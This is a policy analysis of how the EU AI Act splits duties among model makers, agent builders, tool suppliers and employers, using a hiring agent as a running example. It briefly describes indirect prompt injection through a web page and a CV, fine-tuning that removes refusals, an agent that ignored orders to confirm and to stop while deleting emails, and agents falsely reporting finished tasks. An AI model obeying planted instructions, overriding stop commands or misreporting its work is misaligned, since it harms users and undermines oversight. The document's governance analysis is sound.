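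The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of Commitment 8, focuses on the four responsibilities because they most need clarifying, and provides a checklist for assigning them. Article 17 will place a looser version of the same duty on providers of high-risk systems, who must set out the responsibilities of management and staff. The provider of the office assistant has no such duty if the assistant stays outside the high-risk class.

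### Fine-tuning and the one-third threshold

Builders often fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples. The Act does not address who must then comply with the rules on models (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). The Commission tried to fill this gap in its 2025 guidelines for model providers. Under these guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

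Suppose the recruitment agent runs on a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Its maker trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The software company then fine-tunes it on two million old applications of about 1,000 tokens each, three times over, or 6 billion tokens in total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token.

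| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 6 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ |

The fine-tuning uses about one eight-hundredth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the company would need about 1.7 billion applications, nearly four times the population of the EU.

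The company may not know how much computing the original training took, because makers must report that figure to the authorities but not to their customers. If the company cannot estimate it either, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The fine-tuning would reach about 8% of the lower threshold.

According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification, such as adding details of the new training data to the original documentation. Attaching an agent to a model does not count as modifying the model, according to *Agents and the EU Act*, a guide by the security vendor Netskope. Netskope also quotes the Commission's estimate that "few modifications may meet" the criterion. Almost every agent builder will therefore be a provider of a system rather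 than a model.

The threshold is weak because it measures the compute used to change a model rather than the effect of the change. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's trained refusals using far less than a third of the original compute. Better tools can make an agent far more capable without any training. Several companies could also modify a model one after another, each staying below the threshold.

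However, a test based on effects would require every small builder to measure a model's "generality" before and after fine-tuning, which few could do. A company that trains a model on old CVs should not have to take on a model maker's duties. The threshold is also only indicative, so the Commission has some room to treat a small but dangerous modification as significant.

### Tool suppliers and written agreements

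The software company also depends on its tool suppliers. If a service that extracts text from scanned CVs drops every second page, the agent will rank those candidates lower, and the company must be able to find out why. Article 25(4) therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The Omnibus added models to this list. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply.

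AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of an agent that issues a refund in a few seconds. The company may later have to explain which model ran, what data the agent used and which policy allowed the payment. It cannot explain this if a supplier holds the records and the contract doesn't mention them.

The rule has large gaps. It covers only high-risk systems, so the provider of the office assistant needs no such agreement, even if it uses the same tools. It also exempts suppliers that offer tools, other than general-purpose models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. A supplier could also refuse to sign. The Act aims its penalties at "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers and a few others but not tool suppliers as such.

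*Regulating AI Agents* considers tool suppliers perhaps the hardest case in the chain, because an agent's abilities and risks depend heavily on them, yet they fall outside the Act's main roles. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with these suppliers. Such terms would reduce legal costs, but they would not give a small software company much leverage over a large email provider.

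### The employer and the applicant

As a deployer, the employer must follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the agent and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. An applicant can ask for an explanation of the agent's role in a rejection and can complain to a market surveillance authority. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act gives individuals no right to sue, so an applicant who wants compensation has to rely on other laws.

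Article 27 requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Ordinary private employers are exempt, which Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise because hiring obviously affects equality. A supermarket chain can therefore use the recruitment agent without the assessment that a town hall must carry out, even if the chain rejects far more people with it.

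### When a customer becomes the provider

These roles can change after the sale. The European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces the amended text, under which another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things.

- **It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.** A staffing agency that resells the recruitment agent under its own brand is an example, although the companies may divide the duties differently by contract.
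- **It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.**
- **It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.**

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives examples of the second and third. The paper is part of a series by the think tank CERRE that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. In one example, a retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Unless the original conformity assessment covered all these changes, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. In another example, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a CV filter on top of it. The company has given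 the chat system a high-risk purpose without changing the system itself.

Once a new provider takes over, the first one is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still help the new one. The Omnibus specified that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The first provider does not have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk.

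Excluding hiring in the terms keeps the office assistant out of the high-risk class and frees its provider from any duty to cooperate with an employer that uses it for hiring anyway. That employer may have to carry out a conformity assessment without being able to demand the technical documents it needs. In practice, this amounts to a ban on using the assistant for hiring. The ban is defensible because the employer was warned and could have bought a recruitment agent, but a manager who uses the assistant to handle job applications has probably never read the terms.

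### New goals and new tools

It is often unclear whether a user has changed an agent's purpose. Schnurr describes HR staff who rank candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and experience systematically. In another case, university teachers use the assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the answers themselves. If the threshold for changing a purpose is low, many ordinary customers become providers of high-risk systems, but if it is high, an employer could run its whole selection process through the assistant and remain a deployer.

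Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, the comparisons are riskier for the employer than the summaries. A more basic difficulty is that the provider defines the intended purpose, and an employee who types one instruction into an assistant has not clearly changed it.

If the manager connects the office assistant to the company's payment system, the assistant can do much more damage, but its purpose and risk class stay the same and nobody acquires new duties under Article 25. By contrast, an employer that connects the recruitment agent to a service that searches applicants' social media becomes the provider if the first assessment did not foresee the connection and the connection affects compliance. The software company remains responsible if it offered the connection on its settings page and assessed it in advance. Schnurr notes that providers therefore have a strategic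 choice about how broadly to define the first assessment.

An agent can also do high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. For example, the manager might go on holiday and tell the assistant to deal with everything in the inbox. The assistant finds the job applications, invites the five strongest candidates and declines the rest. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because it assumes that someone made a deliberate choice. If the provider had properly excluded hiring, there may be no provider of a high-risk system in this case, even though thirty-five people lost a job opportunity. The provider could reduce the problem by making the assistant stop and ask when it recognises a job application.

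### Tools the agent finds for itself

Some agents search a directory for a suitable tool and connect to it while they are running. Their builders cannot sign the written agreement required by Article 25(4) with a supplier they have never heard of. The safest course for the builder of a high-risk agent is to limit it to a list of approved tools, each covered by a contract or an open-source licence. The recruitment agent would lose little because it needs the same few tools every day, but a research agent that feeds high-risk decisions would lose more.

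Many connectors, the small programs that link an agent to a service, are free and open-source, but the service itself is often commercial. The open-source exemption would cover the connector, but the company running the service might still need an agreement.

The position of ordinary websites is even less clear. An agent that reads a candidate's online portfolio uses that site in some sense, but it would be absurd to require a contract with its owner. Yet Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an attack in which someone hid instructions in a web page, and an agent browsing for a user followed them and sent the user's login credentials to an outside server. No supply contract would have prevented this, so the model maker and the builder have to provide the defence. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act requires only model makers to address malicious use, while agent builders face general cybersecurity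 requirements that were not written with such attacks in mind.

### Agents from different companies

Schnurr's hospital example shows how harm can arise between systems that each work properly. One system scores how risky an operation is for a patient. A second uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. Each comes from a different vendor and has passed its own assessment. The first vendor then releases a routine update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The update was planned in advance and probably isn't a substantial modification, so no new assessment follows.

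Agents that negotiate or trade with each other could produce such effects much faster. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren describes a market crash in which trading algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion within minutes, although no individual system malfunctioned.

Article 72 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. But the alarm vendor can only analyse what it can observe, and it may not learn of the other vendor's update until the alarms go wrong. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, the Code of Practice acknowledges risks from interacting agents but does not explain how to reduce them or whether model makers are responsible for them. *Regulating AI Agents* suggests that the AI Office or another central body pool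 the information companies already report under the Act. This would help regulators see patterns, but probably not in time to stop a crash that lasts minutes.

### Who should carry which duty

*Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, was an early attempt to divide these duties. In an April 2025 talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, its co-author Staes-Polet explains the principle that each company should do what its knowledge and resources allow. Model makers map the broad ways a model could cause harm, builders turn these into specific scenarios, and deployers complete a much simpler form.

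For the recruitment agent, the model maker might warn that the model can infer ethnicity from names. The software company would then test the agent on identical CVs under different names, and the employer would report the kinds of job and applicant it uses the agent for. Staes-Polet argues that model makers bear a particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and money. Nannini and colleagues quote the report's conclusion that the technical standards meant to support the Act "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

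Dividing duties by knowledge is sensible, but it works only if the knowledge reaches the people who need it. *Regulating AI Agents*, which extends the 2025 analysis, describes a "many-hands problem" in which several companies shape what an agent does and none has a complete view of the risks. It argues that companies further down the chain need technical means to monitor or override an agent, as well as documents from the model maker. It also warns, based on American experience with software, that vendors tend to push risks onto customers who have little control over them.

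*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) rejects giving all the duties to one company, because that company would answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. The arrangement would be simpler, though, and an applicant would at least know whom to blame. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of a system, from the computing hardware to the records of what it did. A company recorded as the owner of the finished agent would not, by that fact alone, be responsible for layers it cannot control. The register would be useful to an investigator, but it would need constant updating for an agent that changes its tools every week.

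The Commission has yet to give its own answer. *Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires it to issue guidelines on Article 25, and MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported that it planned to develop several sets of guidelines that year. The Article 25 guidelines were still forthcoming when Schnurr wrote in June 2026, and there was no sign of a published version by early December. Companies that build or buy hiring agents may have to start negotiating their contracts without them.

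## Assessing before release a system that changes afterwards

From December 2027, the software company will have to assess its recruitment agent before selling it. But the agent's model, tools and instructions will probably all change within a year or two, sometimes because of another company's decision.

### The work before release

Article 9 requires a risk management system, in which the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimates them under normal use and foreseeable misuse. The provider should remove risks through design where it can, add safeguards against those that remain, and give deployers the information and training they need. It must also test the AI system before release, using metrics and thresholds it set in advance. The recruitment agent, for example, could rank women below men with the same experience or, less obviously, obey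 a sentence that an applicant hid in a CV telling it to put that CV first.

Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use, which is difficult for a hiring agent because there is no agreed list of who deserved an interview. The software company could measure how often the agent agrees with experienced recruiters, but a high score might only mean that it reproduces their biases.

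On cybersecurity, Nannini and colleagues argue that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction, especially after reading a malicious document. The limit has to be set outside the model, for example by using a mailbox connection that has no delete function. They also want the agent to have no more access than the person using it. Otherwise a receptionist could obtain salary data by asking the agent for it.

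Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, incident reports and later modifications. The provider must also draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The Omnibus simplified the documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger.

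The conformity assessment under Article 43 then brings all this together. Who carries it out depends on the type of system.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Products under Annex I | Normally a notified body, under the procedure in the product's own law |

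The software company therefore assesses the recruitment agent itself. It checks its quality management system against Article 17, examines its documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan for the agent match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Providers of biometric systems cannot yet assess their own systems, because no harmonised standard covers the technical requirements they would have to meet.

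### The state of the standards

A requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy gives a provider little to test against. Harmonised standards should supply the detail, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption takes effect once the Commission has checked the finished standard against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal.

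In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. According to the European Parliament's research service, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They then decided that a draft could skip the final formal vote if it passed the earlier consultation, called the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments on a draft that skips the vote can only be addressed in the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already found.

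Only the standard on quality management, EN 18286, has legal effect so far. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application to 14 October, after the Commission cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". That is a strong claim for a standard about procedures. A company could follow it closely and still sell an agent that ranks people badly, because the presumption of conformity mainly concerns the management system required by Article 17.

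Assessment is still possible without the missing standards. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the consultation draft of EN 18286, allows providers to meet the technical requirements through other standards or their own solutions. The provider then has to prove that its method is good enough, without a presumption in its favour. Nannini and colleagues warn against relying on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that companies often cite. That standard is for managing risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people outside it.

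Three of the drafts give some idea of what providers of agents can expect. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers the system's whole life and includes interaction with other AI systems in its definition of foreseeable misuse. Nannini and colleagues, who worked from an earlier version, expect that providers will have to consider how autonomously a system acts. For the recruitment agent, this would mean recording which steps run without a person and what could go wrong at each one. The draft requires the provider to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so two companies could follow it and tolerate very different numbers of wrongly rejected applicants. Public consultation on the draft in Germany ended on 11 November 2026, according to the German standards body's page for it, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

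The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, defines "indirect prompt injection", such as an instruction that an applicant hides in a CV. It treats an agent's standing instructions as part of its configuration and includes requirements for simulated attacks and for testing at certain points in the system's life, but its clause on threats related to generative AI is less than a page long. Nannini and colleagues found in April that recent research on attacks against agents had come too late for the drafts they saw. The catalogue lists January 2027 as the standard's planned publication date.

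*AI trustworthiness framework*, CEN's draft on logging, has a clause on events that may indicate a substantial modification. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for hiring systems begin.

The robustness standard appears to be the furthest behind, although robustness matters most for an agent that keeps changing. The standards bodies had planned to cover robustness and accuracy together but have since separated them. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as part 4 of the series, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the date work began on part 5, robustness.

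### What counts as a substantial modification

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the provider has stopped selling the system and only existing customers use it. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

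Providers can therefore avoid repeated assessments by planning changes ahead. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The recruitment agent does not continue to learn, since its model's parameters stay fixed, but its provider can achieve much the same result under Article 3(23), which excludes planned changes to any system from the definition of "substantial modification".

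The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A sentence reserving the right to improve the agent from time to time would surely be too vague. A credible plan would name the kind of change, the tests the new version must pass and the results that would stop its release. For a new model, the software company could commit to repeating all its tests and releasing the update only if accuracy does not fall and any gap between men's and women's results stays below a stated limit.

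The word "affects" is also unclear. A change that makes a compliant system non-compliant certainly affects compliance, but one that only makes the old test results unreliable may do so too. Recital 128 supports the broader reading, because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Schnurr reports that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, a cautious provider should assume it needs new evidence whenever the old evidence no longer describes the product.

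### Five changes to the recruitment agent

On this cautious reading, the rule applies to five common changes as follows.

| Change | Is a new assessment due? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Yes, unless the first assessment planned for it | The model produces the ranking, so the old test results may no longer hold |
| New tool | Only if it affects compliance or the purpose | A second calendar service changes little; a search of applicants' social media adds new data and new risks |
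| Accumulated memory | No, if the provider assessed the memory function and the agent stays within its limits | Expected adaptation is part of the assessed design |
| Edited instruction | Only if it affects compliance or the purpose | Politer emails leave the ranking alone; penalising career gaps does not |
| Change in an outside service | Usually not, unless the service is part of the assessed system | The agent's surroundings have changed, but the provider must still check the effect |

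The software company may not know when its model changes, because the model's maker could update it under the same name. Article 3(23) applies regardless of who makes the change, so the product could be substantially modified even if the company changed nothing itself. A contract for a fixed version prevents this for a while, but makers eventually retire old versions, so the company should include replacement models in its plan from the start.

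This company could manage a new assessment by reusing much of its earlier work, repeating the tests, updating the documents and signing a new declaration. The provider of a biometric system has to go back to a notified body, which takes longer and costs more. This gives the provider a reason to postpone updates, including those that would make the system safer.

Editing one sentence of the agent's instructions can change a ranking more than replacing the model does. If the edit makes the agent penalise career gaps, for example, it will probably reject more mothers. The provider can let employers change the tone of emails and the requirements of a job while locking the instructions that control how the agent weighs candidates. An employer that gets around the lock may itself become the provider under the Act.

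Changes caused by an agent's memory are harder to classify. Nannini and colleagues distinguish expected adaptation, such as choosing from a documented set of tools, from continuous learning that changes the model itself. Such learning may be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it. They also describe "emergent" drift, which occurs when an agent finds unforeseen ways to use its tools or when its memory gradually changes how it works. For example, the recruitment agent might record that an employer has turned down six graduates of one university and begin to rank other graduates of that university lower. The product would then have changed without anyone updating it, and no specific date would mark the change. The provider could erase the memory after each vacancy, but the agent would then also lose its record of the employer's legitimate preferences.

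An update to an outside service, such as one that reads scanned CVs, is a change to the AI system if the provider included that service within the boundary of the assessed system. Even if the service lies outside that boundary, an update may cause the agent to miss qualifications. The provider cannot ignore this problem, because Article 15 requires the agent to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults.

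### Telling drift from ordinary variation

To tell whether an agent has drifted, a provider needs to know how much the agent's output varies when nothing has changed. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the agent may produce two different shortlists from the same forty applications. Small differences can grow over a long task because each step builds on earlier results. If a borderline candidate reaches the shortlist in 60% of runs, two runs will give different results for that candidate 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The Act requires consistent performance but does not set a limit on such differences.

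Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath of systems in which several language-model agents work together. Rath introduced an "Agent Stability Index" and identified three kinds of drift: semantic, coordination and behavioural. The study found that the decline was measurable but not linear, and that current monitoring tools are poorly suited to detecting it. A system that changes little for three months may therefore change a lot in the fourth. Nannini and colleagues add that providers have almost no validated tests for systems of several agents.

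Rare errors are especially hard to track. Suppose the recruitment agent wrongly excluded 2% of qualified applicants in its release tests, and a later change raises this to 3%. The standard formula for comparing two error rates gives the number of qualified applicants needed from each period, for an 80% chance of detecting the increase and a 5% risk of a false alarm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

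To notice the change, an employer that receives forty applications per vacancy would need almost a hundred vacancies before it and as many after it, even if every applicant were qualified. Someone would also have to check which rejections were wrong. Few employers could do this, although the change means that the agent wrongly rejects 50% more people.

The software company is in a better position because it can run 200 test applications twenty times each and obtain 4,000 results without waiting for a vacancy. It can repeat the tests after every update and compare the results with those from the release tests. But the 200 applications may not include the kind of CV that the agent now handles worse. A clean test copy also lacks the memory that the agent has built up at each customer, so the company needs to test the agent with copies of that memory too.

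### Whether a drifting agent can comply

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioural drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They argue that a conformity assessment covers only a certain range of behaviour, and the provider must be able to show that the agent stays within it. A provider that cannot reconstruct the agent's tools, memory and rules at the time of a decision cannot distinguish a real shift from ordinary variation, so it cannot tell whether a substantial modification has occurred. It also falls short on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring.

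The draft logging standard supports the idea that the provider must be able to show this. It defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system operated in conformity with the version placed on the market. Nannini and colleagues call for replayable records, which is a stricter requirement, but exact replay may be impossible if the agent relied on a web page that has since changed.

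However, they are wrong to describe the conclusion as the current legal position. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so the conclusion is better understood as a prediction about December 2027.

Because the argument concerns "untraceable" drift, it does not apply to a provider that can trace drift, and Nannini and colleagues explain how to do so. The provider saves the agent's tool list, memory and rules at regular intervals and compares its behaviour with the results of the first assessment. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the provider reassesses the agent and follows a written procedure to decide whether the change is substantial. The conclusion is therefore closer to a design requirement than to a ban. The recruitment agent could probably meet it with a fixed model version, a short list of tools and a memory that the provider regularly checks or erases. An agent that finds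 its own tools and keeps its memory for years would have much more difficulty meeting it.

The best reply to the argument relies on the monitoring that Article 72 requires after release. The provider must plan this monitoring in advance, actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. Article 9 requires the provider to use the findings in its risk management. The legislators evidently expected systems to behave in ways that the first assessment had missed. On this view, a provider can comply without guaranteeing that its agent will never drift, as long as it looks for problems and corrects them.

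This reply succeeds against the view that a provider must rule out drift altogether, but it does not help a provider whose monitoring cannot detect drift. Complaints will not be enough to reveal it, since a rejected applicant cannot know that the agent would have ranked the same CV higher last month. The agent's own reports may also be unreliable. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed that they had not.

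Nannini and colleagues are therefore right about agents whose providers cannot detect drift, but their conclusion does not apply to all high-risk agents. Useful monitoring of the recruitment agent can be simple. In addition to the software company's repeated tests, a recruiter at each employer could read a random sample of rejected applications every month without seeing the agent's ranking. This would also reveal some errors the agent has made since its release.

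## Human oversight of many fast steps

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. A recruiter's monthly review of a sample of rejected applications is not enough on its own, because it finds the agent's mistakes weeks after the candidates have received their rejection emails. The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only classification, not how many of an agent's steps a person must check, so employers will need other guidance on that question.

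### The provider's duty and the employer's

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the recruitment agent |
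|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the agent reads scanned CVs badly and can see when rejections suddenly rise |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The screen shows some applications before it shows the agent's ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows what the ranking measures and what it leaves out |
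| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can change the shortlist before any email goes out |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop control blocks all further emails and lists the candidates who already have one |

The last two abilities are harder to provide for an agent than for a program that only produces scores. A recruiter can ignore a score, but if the recruiter stops the agent after twenty of its thirty-five rejections, twenty people already have an email that nobody can retract. A provider could hold each outgoing email for an hour so that the recruiter can still cancel it.

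The stop control also has to work even if the model does not cooperate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Nannini and colleagues warn that training may lead a model to evade oversight.

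Oversight must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A hiring agent that sends rejections on its own therefore needs stronger oversight than one that only drafts them for a recruiter, even though both are in the same risk class.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A trainee who is not allowed to halt a hiring round lacks the authority, and a manager who supervises fifty agents between meetings arguably lacks the support. The employer can organise its staff as it likes, provided it carries out the measures in the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority.

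The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but the duty it attaches is rather weak. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but a recruiter who knows about the bias can still approve a bad shortlist when tired or rushed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The employer controls much of that context, including the recruiter's workload and deadlines. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance testing cannot easily cover such requirements. An inspector can confirm that a recruiter attended a training course, but not nearly as easily that the recruiter would notice an unfair ranking.

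### Four arrangements and their costs

Article 14 does not prescribe when a person must step in. There are four basic arrangements, and an employer can combine them.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The agent waits for a person before each tool call | Many hours of work, and most of the agent's speed |
| Approval of selected actions | Software pauses the agent only before actions that meet set criteria | Harmful actions that the criteria miss go ahead |
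| Live monitoring with a stop control | A person watches the agent work and interrupts it when necessary | The person must keep up and may react too late |
| Review afterwards | A person checks the results, or a sample of them | The harm has already happened |

Live monitoring works well for slow tasks with visible intermediate results. It works poorly for the recruitment agent, which could send thirty-five rejections before a recruiter had finished reading one CV. Reviewing actions afterwards takes little effort and works well when someone can undo them, as long as the agent keeps adequate records.

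Human reviewers can also be allowed to change an agent's proposed action, as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the controls that major agent platforms now offer. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action, or can hand it over so that the person can change its details or add missing information. The second option takes longer, but it would help a recruiter who agrees with a rejection but objects to the wording.

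Approving every action quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a large employer runs fifty agents, each agent takes 200 actions a day, and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action:

50 × 200 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours of review a day

Twelve people would have to spend seven hours a day just approving steps, and the agents would spend most of their time waiting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who said approval defeats the point of being faster when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

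If software refers only 2% of the 10,000 actions to a person, one reviewer can handle those 200 in an hour and forty minutes. The other 9,800 go ahead without prior human review, so the safety of the arrangement depends on whether the software picks the right 200.

### Choosing the actions to refer

Four criteria are useful for most agents.

- **Reversibility.** An agent can move a file back to its old folder, but it cannot recall an email or restore a permanently deleted mailbox.
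- **Money.** An employer can require approval for payments above €100, for example. It also needs a daily limit, because an agent could otherwise make fifty payments of €99.
- **Effect on a person.** A rejection or a dismissal deserves more attention than a change to a spreadsheet's layout.
- **Access to sensitive data.** Reading a medical file changes nothing in the file but can still violate someone's privacy.

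The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers apply similar criteria to whole systems. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (16 November 2026) recommends stronger oversight for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

Software practitioners already use most of these criteria informally. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 77% check a request more carefully when it would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when the request is unexpected. While 98% are more comfortable granting read-only access, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, so a filter that automatically approves every read request would not match what these users want. Whether the action fits the task may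 be a fifth criterion, since 67% are less willing to approve an action that does not.

A referral rate of 2% looks realistic for an average agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But one of Anthropic's Claude models classified the calls, often without seeing what the customer's system did next, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually undo a change.

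The recruitment agent is far from this average. If it handles forty applications a day and ends each one with an email, a fifth of its 200 daily actions are irreversible and affect a person. Reviewing every such email from fifty agents would take a person about 17 hours a day at 30 seconds each.

It would also achieve little, because a polite, correctly addressed rejection email can still be unfair, and nothing in it shows that the candidate was better than someone on the shortlist. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a new problem that agents add to the familiar weaknesses of permission prompts, since the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. The employer could instead use the 17 hours to spend twenty minutes on each agent's ranking before any email goes out. The recruiter would see all forty candidates together and could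 open some of the lowest-ranked applications.

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful sequence. An AI office assistant may be allowed to read a salary file and to email a supplier, but it should not email the file's contents to the supplier. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes software that checks the steps the agent has taken, pauses it when a rule requires approval, and shows the relevant earlier steps to the person who decides.

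### How users supervise agents in practice

Research on automation gives reasons to doubt that people will do this work well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews that research and describes how people accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The review draws on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over.

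Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, found that supervision changes with experience. At the time, the agent asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users.

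Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but users' interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance. The most common reason for them, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Steering an agent in these ways is different from catching a dangerous action. Customers' agents also had less supervision on harder work, with a person involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

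Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

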